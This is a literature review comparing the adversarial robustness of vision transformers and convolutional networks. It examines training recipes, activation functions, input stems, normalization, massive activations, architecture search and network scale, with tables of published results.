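Bai and colleagues' fix for DeiT-S still used heavy augmentation after the first ten epochs. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that removing most of the augmentation worked better. After trying 32 variations on a hundred ImageNet classes, they settled on light augmentation (crops, flips and color changes), ten times the usual weight decay, and an attack budget that grows during the first ten epochs. On the full dataset, these changes raised the accuracy of XCiT-S12, a newer transformer, from 28.70% to 41.78% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Lighter augmentation accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. They also found no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy fell steadily to about zero as the budget grew to 16/255, and the gradient-free attack did not succeed on any image where the gradient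 attacks had failed.

They then applied the recipe to other networks:

| Network | Main way of combining positions | Weights (millions) | Robust accuracy, usual heavy recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 29 | 0.08% (training collapsed) | 44.44% |
| XCiT-S12 | Attention | 26 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | Attention | 22 | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Average pooling | 22 | 34.08% | 34.72% |

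The best network of this size was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, although Debenedetti and colleagues developed the training recipe on a transformer and present their work as a case for transformers. ConvNeXt-T's designers borrowed GELU, layer normalization, a first step that cuts the image into patches, and nearly everything else from transformers except attention. Comparing it with a transformer therefore tests the effect of attention better than using an old ResNet would, and here attention gave no advantage. ConvNeXt-T also scored higher when they trained and tested the networks on ℓ2 attacks, with 41.44% to XCiT-S12's 39.94%.

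The rankings also depend heavily on the recipe. Under the heavy one DeiT-S beat XCiT-S12 by four points, and under the light one it lost by nearly four, while ConvNeXt-T went from last place to first. Anyone who had tested these networks with the heavy recipe alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about all three. (PoolFormer-M12 gained little, but it kept the old weight decay, because its training collapsed with the new one.)

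In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that, on smaller datasets, the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-S did no better than guessing unless training capped the size of the gradient at each step. Starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet added about 16 points of robust accuracy. They also weakened the attack early in training by having it ignore some attention layers and leave some patches unchanged. This raised the robust accuracy of ConViT-B, a transformer with a bias toward nearby patches, from 34.21% to 49.33% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

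With their recipe, transformers still scored lower than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 but clearly higher on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution. Swin-Ti, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scored 43.98% on CIFAR-10 and 71.80% on Imagenette, while ResNet-50 scored 49.02% and 61.00%. On all of ImageNet, a larger Swin scored 38.61% and a wide ResNet scored 38.14%. Mo and colleagues suspect that transformers suit larger images. They may be right, but they searched for a good transformer recipe and used a default one for the convolutional networks, so the comparison may favor the transformers, particularly on Imagenette.

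The advice in these papers often conflicts. Mo and colleagues recommend SGD for transformers, but it had worked badly for Bai and colleagues. Mo and colleagues also found CutMix helpful, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues got better results without it. The experiments differ in dataset, starting weights and gradient clipping, any of which could explain the disagreements. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes transformers as more fragile than convolutional networks in adversarial training. But ResNet-50 collapsed when trained with a transformer's optimizer, and ConvNeXt-T collapsed with heavy augmentation, so at least part of this fragility comes from a training recipe that doesn't suit the network.

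### A transformer overtakes on CIFAR-10

Wide ResNets, which have many more channels per layer than standard ResNets, led the CIFAR-10 rankings for years. Transformers tend to overfit CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, added 50 million synthetic images generated by a diffusion model. The best wide ResNets had already used the same images, so the comparison is fairly even on data.

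After 2,000 epochs, Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, which cuts the image into patches two pixels wide, had 71.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and WideResNet-70-16 had 70.69%. The difference is 62 of the 10,000 test images, which is small enough for tuning to produce. Both networks used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss adds a penalty, weighted by a number β, for letting an attack change the network's output. They tried five values of β and kept 3, which gave the best test result. With β = 6, the transformer would have scored 70.69%, the same as the wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, ViT-B/2 led by 0.07 points.

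The stronger argument for the transformer is its efficiency. ViT-B/2 has 85 million weights and needs 21.85 billion operations, while the wide ResNet has 267 million weights and needs 38.81 billion operations. This is a real advantage if a fair match means equal computation, though it concerns the resources robustness requires more than how much robustness an architecture can reach.

Wu and colleagues' best figure, 74.97%, comes from a larger transformer, ViT-L/2, with 302 million weights and 10,000 epochs of training. The same network reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, so about 2.8 points came from training five times as long. They didn't train a wide ResNet for 10,000 epochs on the same images, so the nearest comparison is with an even larger wide ResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues built in 2024. By Wu and colleagues' account, it reached 73.71% in 10,000 epochs with more and better synthetic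 images. The transformer's 1.3-point lead despite poorer data is suggestive, but the training wasn't matched.

The transformer's lead might also have come from its optimizer, since it was trained with a newer one called Lion and the wide ResNets were trained with SGD. To check, Wu and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with Lion and got 67.42%, practically the same as its 67.31% with SGD. This is decent evidence that SGD didn't hold the wide ResNets back, although the test used WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million weights, because the network in the main comparison would have taken too much compute to retrain. The transformer learned poorly with SGD, reaching only 75.06% on unaltered images instead of 94.35%. In Bai and colleagues' results, a transformer also did badly with the convolutional network's optimizer.

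### Starting from pre-trained networks

People with only a few thousand images usually adapt a pre-trained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 pre-trained networks, built on 19 architectures, by adapting each to six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of adjusting the weights. This produced 1,440 adapted networks, and testing each one on unaltered images, three kinds of attack and ordinary image damage gave 7,200 measurements.

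With all weights trainable for 50 epochs, a convolutional network came first on every dataset. The larger ConvNeXt-B did best overall, averaging 66% accuracy over all datasets and conditions. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, which combines convolution with attention, followed at about 63%. Among networks with 5 to 10 million weights, a hybrid came first.

Two of the five conditions behind these rankings involve no attacker, so the rankings measure more than resistance to attacks. Tuning was also somewhat uneven, because each network got the same amount of computation and slower networks could therefore try fewer settings. TRADES improved the average rank of convolutional and hybrid networks over ordinary adversarial training but made no difference for attention-based ones, so a benchmark using only the ordinary method would have shown a smaller convolutional lead.

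The benchmark also measured how closely a network's results under one condition tracked its results under the others. The average correlation was 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for attention-based networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones. A good score against one kind of attack therefore predicted good scores under other conditions less reliably for convolutional networks, even though the best of them scored highest overall.

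The strong results of hybrids are a little surprising, given that *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (2026) found that adversarially trained transformers rely more on distant than on nearby patches in their early layers. The paper suggests that adding convolution-like biases to a transformer may therefore work against adversarial training, and it proposes a two-stage training method to reduce the conflict. The two results can both be right if the conflict matters mainly without pre-training, or if good training can overcome it.

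### How far training outweighs architecture

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image must move to reach the decision boundary, where the network's classification changes. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest such move, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on through 50 directions. The boundary was close in many directions, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next.

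Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs and made it flatter. In one pair of networks, worst-case ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. Paiton and colleagues conclude that training affects the boundary much more than architecture does. However, their main comparison was between ResNet-50 and a 70-layer wide ResNet, two closely related convolutional networks. It would be surprising if switching between them changed the boundary as much as adversarial training did.

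The comparisons between families also point this way, and they better show how much training and architecture each contribute. On ImageNet, with perturbations of 4/255, adversarial training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under attack from zero to between 26% and 36%. Within that range, changing the activation function made a difference of nine points, and choosing between ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S under the light recipe made a difference of about six and a half. Architecture therefore makes a worthwhile difference, but only after adversarial training, which provides most of the robustness.

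### Natural changes to images

Transformers have a stronger record when test images differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack. Bai and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that classifiers often get wrong, ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage, and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes an object's texture but keeps its shape. Even after they searched for the best schedule, optimizer and augmentation for ResNet-50, the transformer DeiT-S did better on all three collections. DeiT-S classified 12.2% of ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-50. On Stylized-ImageNet the figures were 13.0% and 10.8%. DeiT-S also had a lower error score on ImageNet-C, 48.0 compared with 52.3.

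Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs, but this didn't pass on the transformer's advantage, and the ResNet-50 reached 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, more than twice the score of the ResNet-50 it imitated. This is fairly strong evidence that something in the transformer's design helps with natural changes in the data, in contrast to the results under adversarial attack.

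The size of the benefit is less certain. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts ResNets at a disadvantage. Even so, after 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S led a ResNet-101 of similar ordinary accuracy by only 1.6 points on that collection, although it kept clearer leads on the other two collections. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that transformers trained on ImageNet alone handled natural changes worse than ResNets did, and did better only after pre-training on much larger datasets. DeiT-S's heavy augmentation may have substituted for the extra data.

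Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to attention, partly because a hybrid of ResNet-18 and a small transformer beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. But the hybrid contained whole transformer blocks, which include GELU and layer normalization as well as attention. When they searched for a better ResNet-50, they did not change its activation function, even though that change had closed the gap under adversarial attack.

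## Do activation functions, input stems, normalization or network shape matter?

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by nine points in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Other researchers have also changed one part of a network at a time and retrained it. Several parts affect robustness, but how much depends heavily on the training recipe and the attack.

### Activation functions

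Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLU weakens adversarial training considerably because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The attack uses that slope to find a perturbation, and the optimizer uses it to update the weights. A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so if a perturbation pushes many units past the jump, the gradient computed beforehand predicts the resulting loss poorly.

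They tested the idea on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, training against a one-step attack at 4/255 and testing against 200 steps of PGD. As a smooth substitute for ReLU they used

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10 this curve, called Parametric Softplus, stays close to ReLU, but its slope rises gradually. At first they kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs and used the smooth slope only for computing gradients during training:

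| Where training used the smooth slope | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks have the same architecture, so the gain of 3.9 points comes entirely from better training. Using Parametric Softplus for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, so about two thirds of this activation's benefit was available without changing the finished network. More training of the usual kind did not match this gain. A second attack step added 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

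The best activation Xie and colleagues tried was SILU, which multiplies its input by a smooth step between 0 and 1 and reached 42.3% robust accuracy. Smooth activations usually also differ from ReLU in responding to negative inputs, so to test smoothness separately they designed a smooth activation that gives zero for every negative input. It reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which is smooth at only one setting. Moving it away from that setting lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a version that stays smooth at every setting lost only half a point. This is good evidence that a kink in the activation function does harm in this setup. But the smooth activations ranged from 38.7% to 42.3%, so something else about the curve must matter too.

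Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because a smooth network gives the attacker better gradients as well. The SILU network's accuracy also barely fell as the attack got longer, from 42.7% at 50 steps to 42.3% at 200, and the attack succeeded completely with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

Smooth activations gave mixed results on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it and tested the network with AutoAttack at 8/255. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but ELU and SILU did significantly worse than ReLU, even though SILU had been the best on ImageNet. Both also had higher error on the training images, so the problem was in fitting the data rather than overfitting. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that later work confirmed the benefit of smooth activations on CIFAR-10. However, *NERO-Net* (Valentim,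 Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) cites Shihua Huang and colleagues (2023), who argue that the benefit of any particular activation depends on training settings such as weight decay.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the ReLU network does. In Singh and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison, a standard ResNet-50 trained against three-step attacks scored 33.18%. Bai and colleagues' GELU version, trained against one-step attacks, scored 35.54%, a gain of 2.4 points rather than nine. The two networks come from different groups and may differ in other ways, but a weak ReLU baseline probably explains part of the nine-point gain.

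### Input stems

The stem is the first part of a network, which turns pixels into internal numbers. A patch stem divides the image into non-overlapping patches, 16 pixels wide in ViT-S and 4 pixels wide in ConvNeXt-T, and converts each patch in a single step. A convolutional stem shrinks the image in stages with small, overlapping convolutions. Singh and colleagues gave ViT-S a stem of four convolutional layers and ConvNeXt-T a stem of two, with each layer halving the image's width and height. This hardly changed the number of weights, which rose from 22.1 to 22.8 million in ViT-S and stayed at 28.6 million in ConvNeXt-T.

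They included a third network, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the layout of a vision transformer but uses convolution instead of attention. They trained all three against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, with and without the new stem, and improved the training recipe in steps. The basic recipe started from random weights and ran for 50 epochs with light augmentation. The full recipe started from a network with ordinary ImageNet training and ran for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. They then used AutoAttack to test every network against ℓ∞ attacks and two kinds not used in training, ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75.

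| Network | Stem | ℓ∞, basic recipe | ℓ∞, full recipe | ℓ2, full recipe | ℓ1, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 37.1% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 37.6% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 31.7% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 33.5% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 31.8% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
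| ViT-S | Convolutional | 34.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Against ℓ∞ attacks, the type used in training, the recipe helped far more than the stem. It added 11.5 points to the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, while the new stem added 0.9. For ViT-S, the recipe added 12.2 points and the stem 4.1. Against the unfamiliar ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, however, the stem added 10 to 13 points in every network, while the full recipe raised ViT-S's ℓ2 accuracy by only 2 points and left its ℓ1 accuracy unchanged. Testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed most of the stem's benefit.

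The table also isolates the effect of attention better than most comparisons, because Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S share a layout. The two are practically tied on ℓ∞ attacks with patch stems, but ViT-S leads by 2.2 points when both use convolutional stems.

The full recipe settles a disagreement about whether heavy augmentation helps training. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it hurt and that ConvNeXt-T collapsed with it. Singh and colleagues also saw ConvNeXt fail with it when they started from random weights. When they started from ordinarily trained weights, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, and it gave ConvNeXt-T another 4.9 points.

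The stem's advantage on unfamiliar attacks depends on these choices too. With the basic recipe, ConvNeXt-T scored 28.9% on ℓ2 attacks with a patch stem and 40.2% with a convolutional one. Starting from an ordinarily trained network brought both to 42.4%. Adding heavy augmentation then lowered the patch version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional version to 47.8%, so the stem may partly work by protecting the network from a side effect of the augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, with a patch stem and light augmentation, scored 45.32% on the same ℓ2 test. The networks with new stems also got 100 extra epochs of ordinary training to adjust to them, so the initial training wasn't quite equal.

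Larger networks benefit less from the convolutional stem. After 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, the stem improved ViT-S by 9.8 points on ℓ2 attacks, but improved the medium-sized ViT-M by only 1.5 and ViT-B by 2.2. On ℓ1 attacks, ViT-B did 1.9 points worse with the stem. For ConvNeXt, the ℓ2 gain fell from 9.7 points in the small version to 1.5 in the large one. Size might not be the reason, because the starting weights of the larger networks may also differ in ways that matter. Singh and colleagues list why the stem helps as an open question.

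They also varied the size of the input image. All eight networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide but were most robust at 256 or 288. The robust accuracy of the large ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change at the same budget per pixel, which is the effect behind Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem. But higher resolution also made unaltered images easier to classify, and this outweighed the attacker's gain at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 it did so only up to 256 pixels.

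### Batch normalization with ordinary training

For an internal number h with mean μ and variance σ² over the training batch, batch normalization computes

$$\tilde h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. After training, when images may arrive one at a time, the network uses stored averages of μ and σ².

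*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalization, mostly using VGG, a plain convolutional design that doesn't depend on it. On CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised an eight-layer VGG's ordinary accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but cut its accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. On photographs of house numbers, it cut accuracy under PGD from 27.1% to about 10%. The CIFAR-10 attacks could change each pixel by only about two brightness levels, and none of these networks had adversarial training. On ImageNet, networks with batch normalization also did worse against attacks transferred from other networks, which is evidence against gradient masking.

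Other kinds of normalization have a similar effect. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also tried layer normalization, which transformers use, and two variants that normalize groups of channels or single channels within one image. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.25 was:

| Network and data | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Single channel |
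|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |

These differences are large only at small attack budgets. When Benz and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by one brightness level, ResNet-50 on ImageNet kept 2.2% accuracy without normalization and 0.5% with batch normalization.

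One proposed cause of the extra vulnerability from batch normalization is that the averages stored during training don't fit adversarial images. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, observed that these images shift the numbers entering the batch normalization layer. When they computed averages from the test batch instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared. But layer normalization stores no averages, and it made Benz and colleagues' networks about as vulnerable as batch normalization did, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

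Galloway and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes networks more vulnerable by discarding information. It gives every neuron the same mean and variance at the start of training, which erases some differences between clear and ambiguous images. They also cite a theoretical result that gradients grow exponentially with depth when many batch normalization layers are stacked.

Benz and colleagues instead connect normalization to the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which only those patterns matched the labels. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch normalization, but never did better than guessing without it. They then made images whose visible content pointed to one class and brittle patterns to another. The network with batch normalization first learned the visible content, reaching about 80% accuracy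 on it, and then largely switched to the brittle patterns. The network without it kept to the visible content throughout.

This is the most convincing of the three accounts because it shows that the design affects which patterns a network learns, though it doesn't settle why. Normalization makes many kinds of learning easier, and brittle patterns may be harder to learn than others. If so, removing normalization protects a network by limiting what it can learn, which also lowers its ordinary accuracy (from 76.5% to 71.6% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet).

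Weight decay can matter more than normalization. Galloway and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack was 53.2% without batch normalization and 8.6% with it. Weight decay raised these figures to 87.9% and 66.2%, so a network with both did better than a network with neither. In a linear classifier on the same digits, weight decay also removed the link between image size and vulnerability. Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalization helped produce that link in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

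### Normalization with adversarial training

When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on adversarial images, batch normalization made no difference to robust accuracy. They reason that such training already discards brittle patterns. Batch normalization becomes a problem when training mixes clean and adversarial images.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet and got 20.9% robust accuracy with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but 39.2% when they left out the clean images. They tested with 2,000 steps of PGD and allowed changes of up to 16/255, but the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class chosen at random, which is harder than producing any error.

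They suspected that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so averaging over both suits neither. To test this, they still trained on both but gave each kind its own batch normalization layers and shared all other weights. With the adversarial layers, the network was 38.3% accurate under attack. With the clean layers, it classified about 79% of clean images correctly, as well as a network with ordinary training. But nobody can tell the network in advance which kind of image it will see. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids this problem by using separate layers only in training and keeping the adversarial set for all images afterwards.

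A simpler solution is to replace batch normalization with group normalization, which normalizes each image separately. With this change, Xie and Yuille's mixed training reached 39.0% accuracy under attack. That is no more robust than training on adversarial images alone with batch normalization, but accuracy on unaltered images was 67.5% instead of 62.3%.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 that normalizes its weights instead of its activations. After mixed training on unaltered and adversarial ImageNet images at 8/255, it classified 74.06% of unaltered images correctly, and 23.56% under PGD attack. The version with batch normalization scored 59.28% and 13.57%. Batch normalization does worst in mixed training, so the gain over a batch-normalized network trained only on adversarial images would be smaller.

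The result also seems to conflict with Xie and Yuille, who said 8/255 was a small enough budget for mixed training to work with batch normalization. The strength of the training attack may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used ten steps and Xie and Yuille used thirty. When Xie and Yuille cut their attack to ten steps at the larger budget, mixed training fell from 20.9% to about 3%, while training on adversarial images alone lost only 2.4 points.

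Layer normalization doesn't seem to hinder adversarial training. The most robust networks in Singh and colleagues' comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, all use it.

### Massive activations

A few activations in a trained network are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described these massive activations in language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported them in image networks too and proposed that they help networks resist attacks.

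The argument starts from the geometry of ReLU. Each unit switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, with x the list of numbers entering the layer, w the unit's weights and b a constant. The distance from x to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If one entry of x is very large, and every unit gives that entry enough weight, x lies far from all the boundaries. A small perturbation then doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear function around that image. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this for a fully connected ReLU network with residual connections. But linearity alone doesn't make a network robust, since the linear classifier at the start of the discussion of causes was easy to attack. The proof therefore supports the claim about boundaries more than the claim about robustness.

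Massive activations and robustness tend to appear together in training. Humayun and colleagues had earlier found that some networks become more robust long after their ordinary accuracy stops improving, as the boundaries move away from the data. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations grow during the same period. They then zeroed the largest activations in three trained networks and, for comparison, the same number chosen at random. Because this lowered ordinary accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether right or wrong.

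| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Boundaries near the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 at random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT (text) | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT (text) | 4 at random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
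| Pythia 160M (text) | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 6 at random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations clearly makes predictions easier to change. But it also greatly reduces the networks' ordinary accuracy, and a network damaged this way may give less confident answers that any attack can flip. Zeroing random activations doesn't control for this, because it barely reduces accuracy. A better control would reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way.

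The attack budgets were also very small. The image transformers and the ResNet-18 faced changes of 0.0025, about two thirds of one brightness level and less than a twelfth of the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. For the language models, the attacker changed the numbers that represent tokens, by 0.01 in the small GPT and 0.001 in Pythia, but a real attacker can only choose different tokens. None of these networks had adversarial training, and the results don't suggest that massive activations would provide useful protection at 8/255.

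The work is evidence against batch normalization, but not against normalization in general. Fahradyan and colleagues removed batch normalization from their ResNet-18 because Humayun and colleagues had found that it prevents the late rise in robustness. They kept layer normalization in the transformers and the rise still occurred, but they didn't train the same transformer without it, so the experiment can't show whether it helps or hurts. Other researchers they cite have traced massive activations to an interaction between normalization and the feed-forward layers, so layer normalization might help create them. The proof leaves out normalization, so its distances don't carry over directly to transformers, where a normalization layer shrinks a huge entry along with everything else.

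### Depth, width and layout

In Xie and colleagues' experiments with SILU, doubling ResNet-50's depth raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points, while a version described as twice as wide gained only 0.2. This comparison is biased toward depth because the deeper network, ResNet-101, has more weights (44.5 million). The wider one, a ResNeXt, splits its channels into groups and has about as many weights as ResNet-50.

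Most convolutional networks work in stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before. In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues found that a wide ResNet can become more robust when its last stage is narrower and shallower, according to Valentim and colleagues. A larger network of the same kind can therefore be less robust if the extra weights are in the last stage. Shihua Huang and colleagues later varied the layers inside each block as well as the depth and width of each stage, and used the results to design a family called RobustResNets. Both groups used adversarial training throughout. They studied only residual networks, so their findings may not apply to transformers.

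Peng and colleagues did similar work on ImageNet and produced RobArch. Singh and colleagues list its small version, with 26.1 million weights, at 44.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. The standard ResNet-50, with 25 million weights and the same three-step training attack, scored 33.18%. That 11-point gap is large for networks of nearly equal size, but RobArch uses about 50% more operations, and its redesign wasn't limited to depth and width. A better training recipe can achieve as much. With Singh and colleagues' full recipe, the unmodified ConvNeXt-T reached 48.60%, about the same as the 48.92% of the large RobArch, which has 104 million weights.

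The stem experiment also compares two layouts of convolutional network. ConvNeXt-T reduces the resolution in stages, while Isotropic ConvNeXt-S keeps it constant after the stem. With the full recipe and convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T led by 3.6 points on ℓ∞ attacks but trailed slightly on ℓ2 attacks and by 3.4 points on ℓ1 attacks. ConvNeXt-T has about a quarter more weights, so its ℓ∞ lead can't be attributed to layout alone.

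### Searching for robust architectures

A program can search through whole designs instead of testing parts one by one. Valentim and colleagues built NERO-Net to do this by evolution. It starts from a known network, makes random changes to the layers and connections, trains each variant briefly, and keeps the best. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates on CIFAR-10. The score combined ordinary accuracy with accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255.

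Valentim and colleagues used ordinary training in their search because, they argue, adversarial training would hide how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. They chose a one-step attack partly for speed and partly because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing among them.

They then trained the winner for longer and compared it with NSGA-Net, the network from which the search had started. Accuracy under attack here counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack:

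| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one-step ℓ∞ | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary, 20-step ℓ∞ | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Ordinary, 20-step ℓ2 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack ℓ∞ | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial, strong ℓ2 attacks | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The evolved network resisted the weak attack used in the search, but twenty steps of PGD defeated it almost completely. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call the network robust. After adversarial training, it did worse than its ancestor on ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.96% over all test images, including those it misclassified without an attack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net.

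They suggest that the recipe suited NSGA-Net, with 3.4 million weights, better than NERO-Net, with 26.7 million. That is possible, although larger networks usually do better under adversarial training. The ten-point gain on ℓ2 attacks is harder to dismiss, because neither the search nor the adversarial training had used such attacks and the gain appeared with both kinds of training.

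## How much does scale contribute?

The number of weights is the easiest part of a network's design to change, and larger networks usually do better under adversarial training. But larger networks also tend to be trained with more images and computation, so it is easy to mistake the gains from those for gains from size. Published results on image classifiers are enough to separate these effects, at least roughly.

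### Reading the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10, nearly all of them trained and tested at 8/255. Most are wide ResNets, whose names give the number of layers and then the width relative to a standard ResNet. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. Some groups retrained a network that others had already used, and some trained several sizes in the same way, so certain pairs of entries work as rough experiments:

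| What changed | From | To | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 60.27% | 16.23 |
| Training of WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 70.69% | 13.55 |
| Size: ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 | 56.66% | 60.73% | 4.07 |
| Size: WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| Size: WideResNet-70-16 to WideResNet-106-16 | 64.20% | 64.58% | 0.38 |
| Layout: WideResNet-70-16, redesigned | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

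Training made by far the largest difference. Mądry and colleagues' original method produced the 44.04% score, while the network that scored 60.27% also learned from ten million synthetic images. Most of the gain didn't depend on those images, because the best WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone scores 58.04%. The same architecture reached 62.83% with extra real photographs.

The three size rows come from Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained four networks in 2021 with the same million synthetic images. Going from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 gained 7.5 points, and making the network another 50% deeper gained almost nothing. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million synthetic images that year and found nearly the same spread across the first three sizes, with scores of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.

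Part of this gain comes from larger networks making fewer mistakes on unaltered images, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack also counts against its robust accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.53% for Rebuffi and colleagues' smallest network and 88.50% for their largest. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the smallest still classified 67.8% correctly under attack and the largest 73.0%. If that share had stayed at 67.8%, robust accuracy would have risen by 3.4 points instead of 7.9, so a little over half of the gain came from better resistance to attacks.

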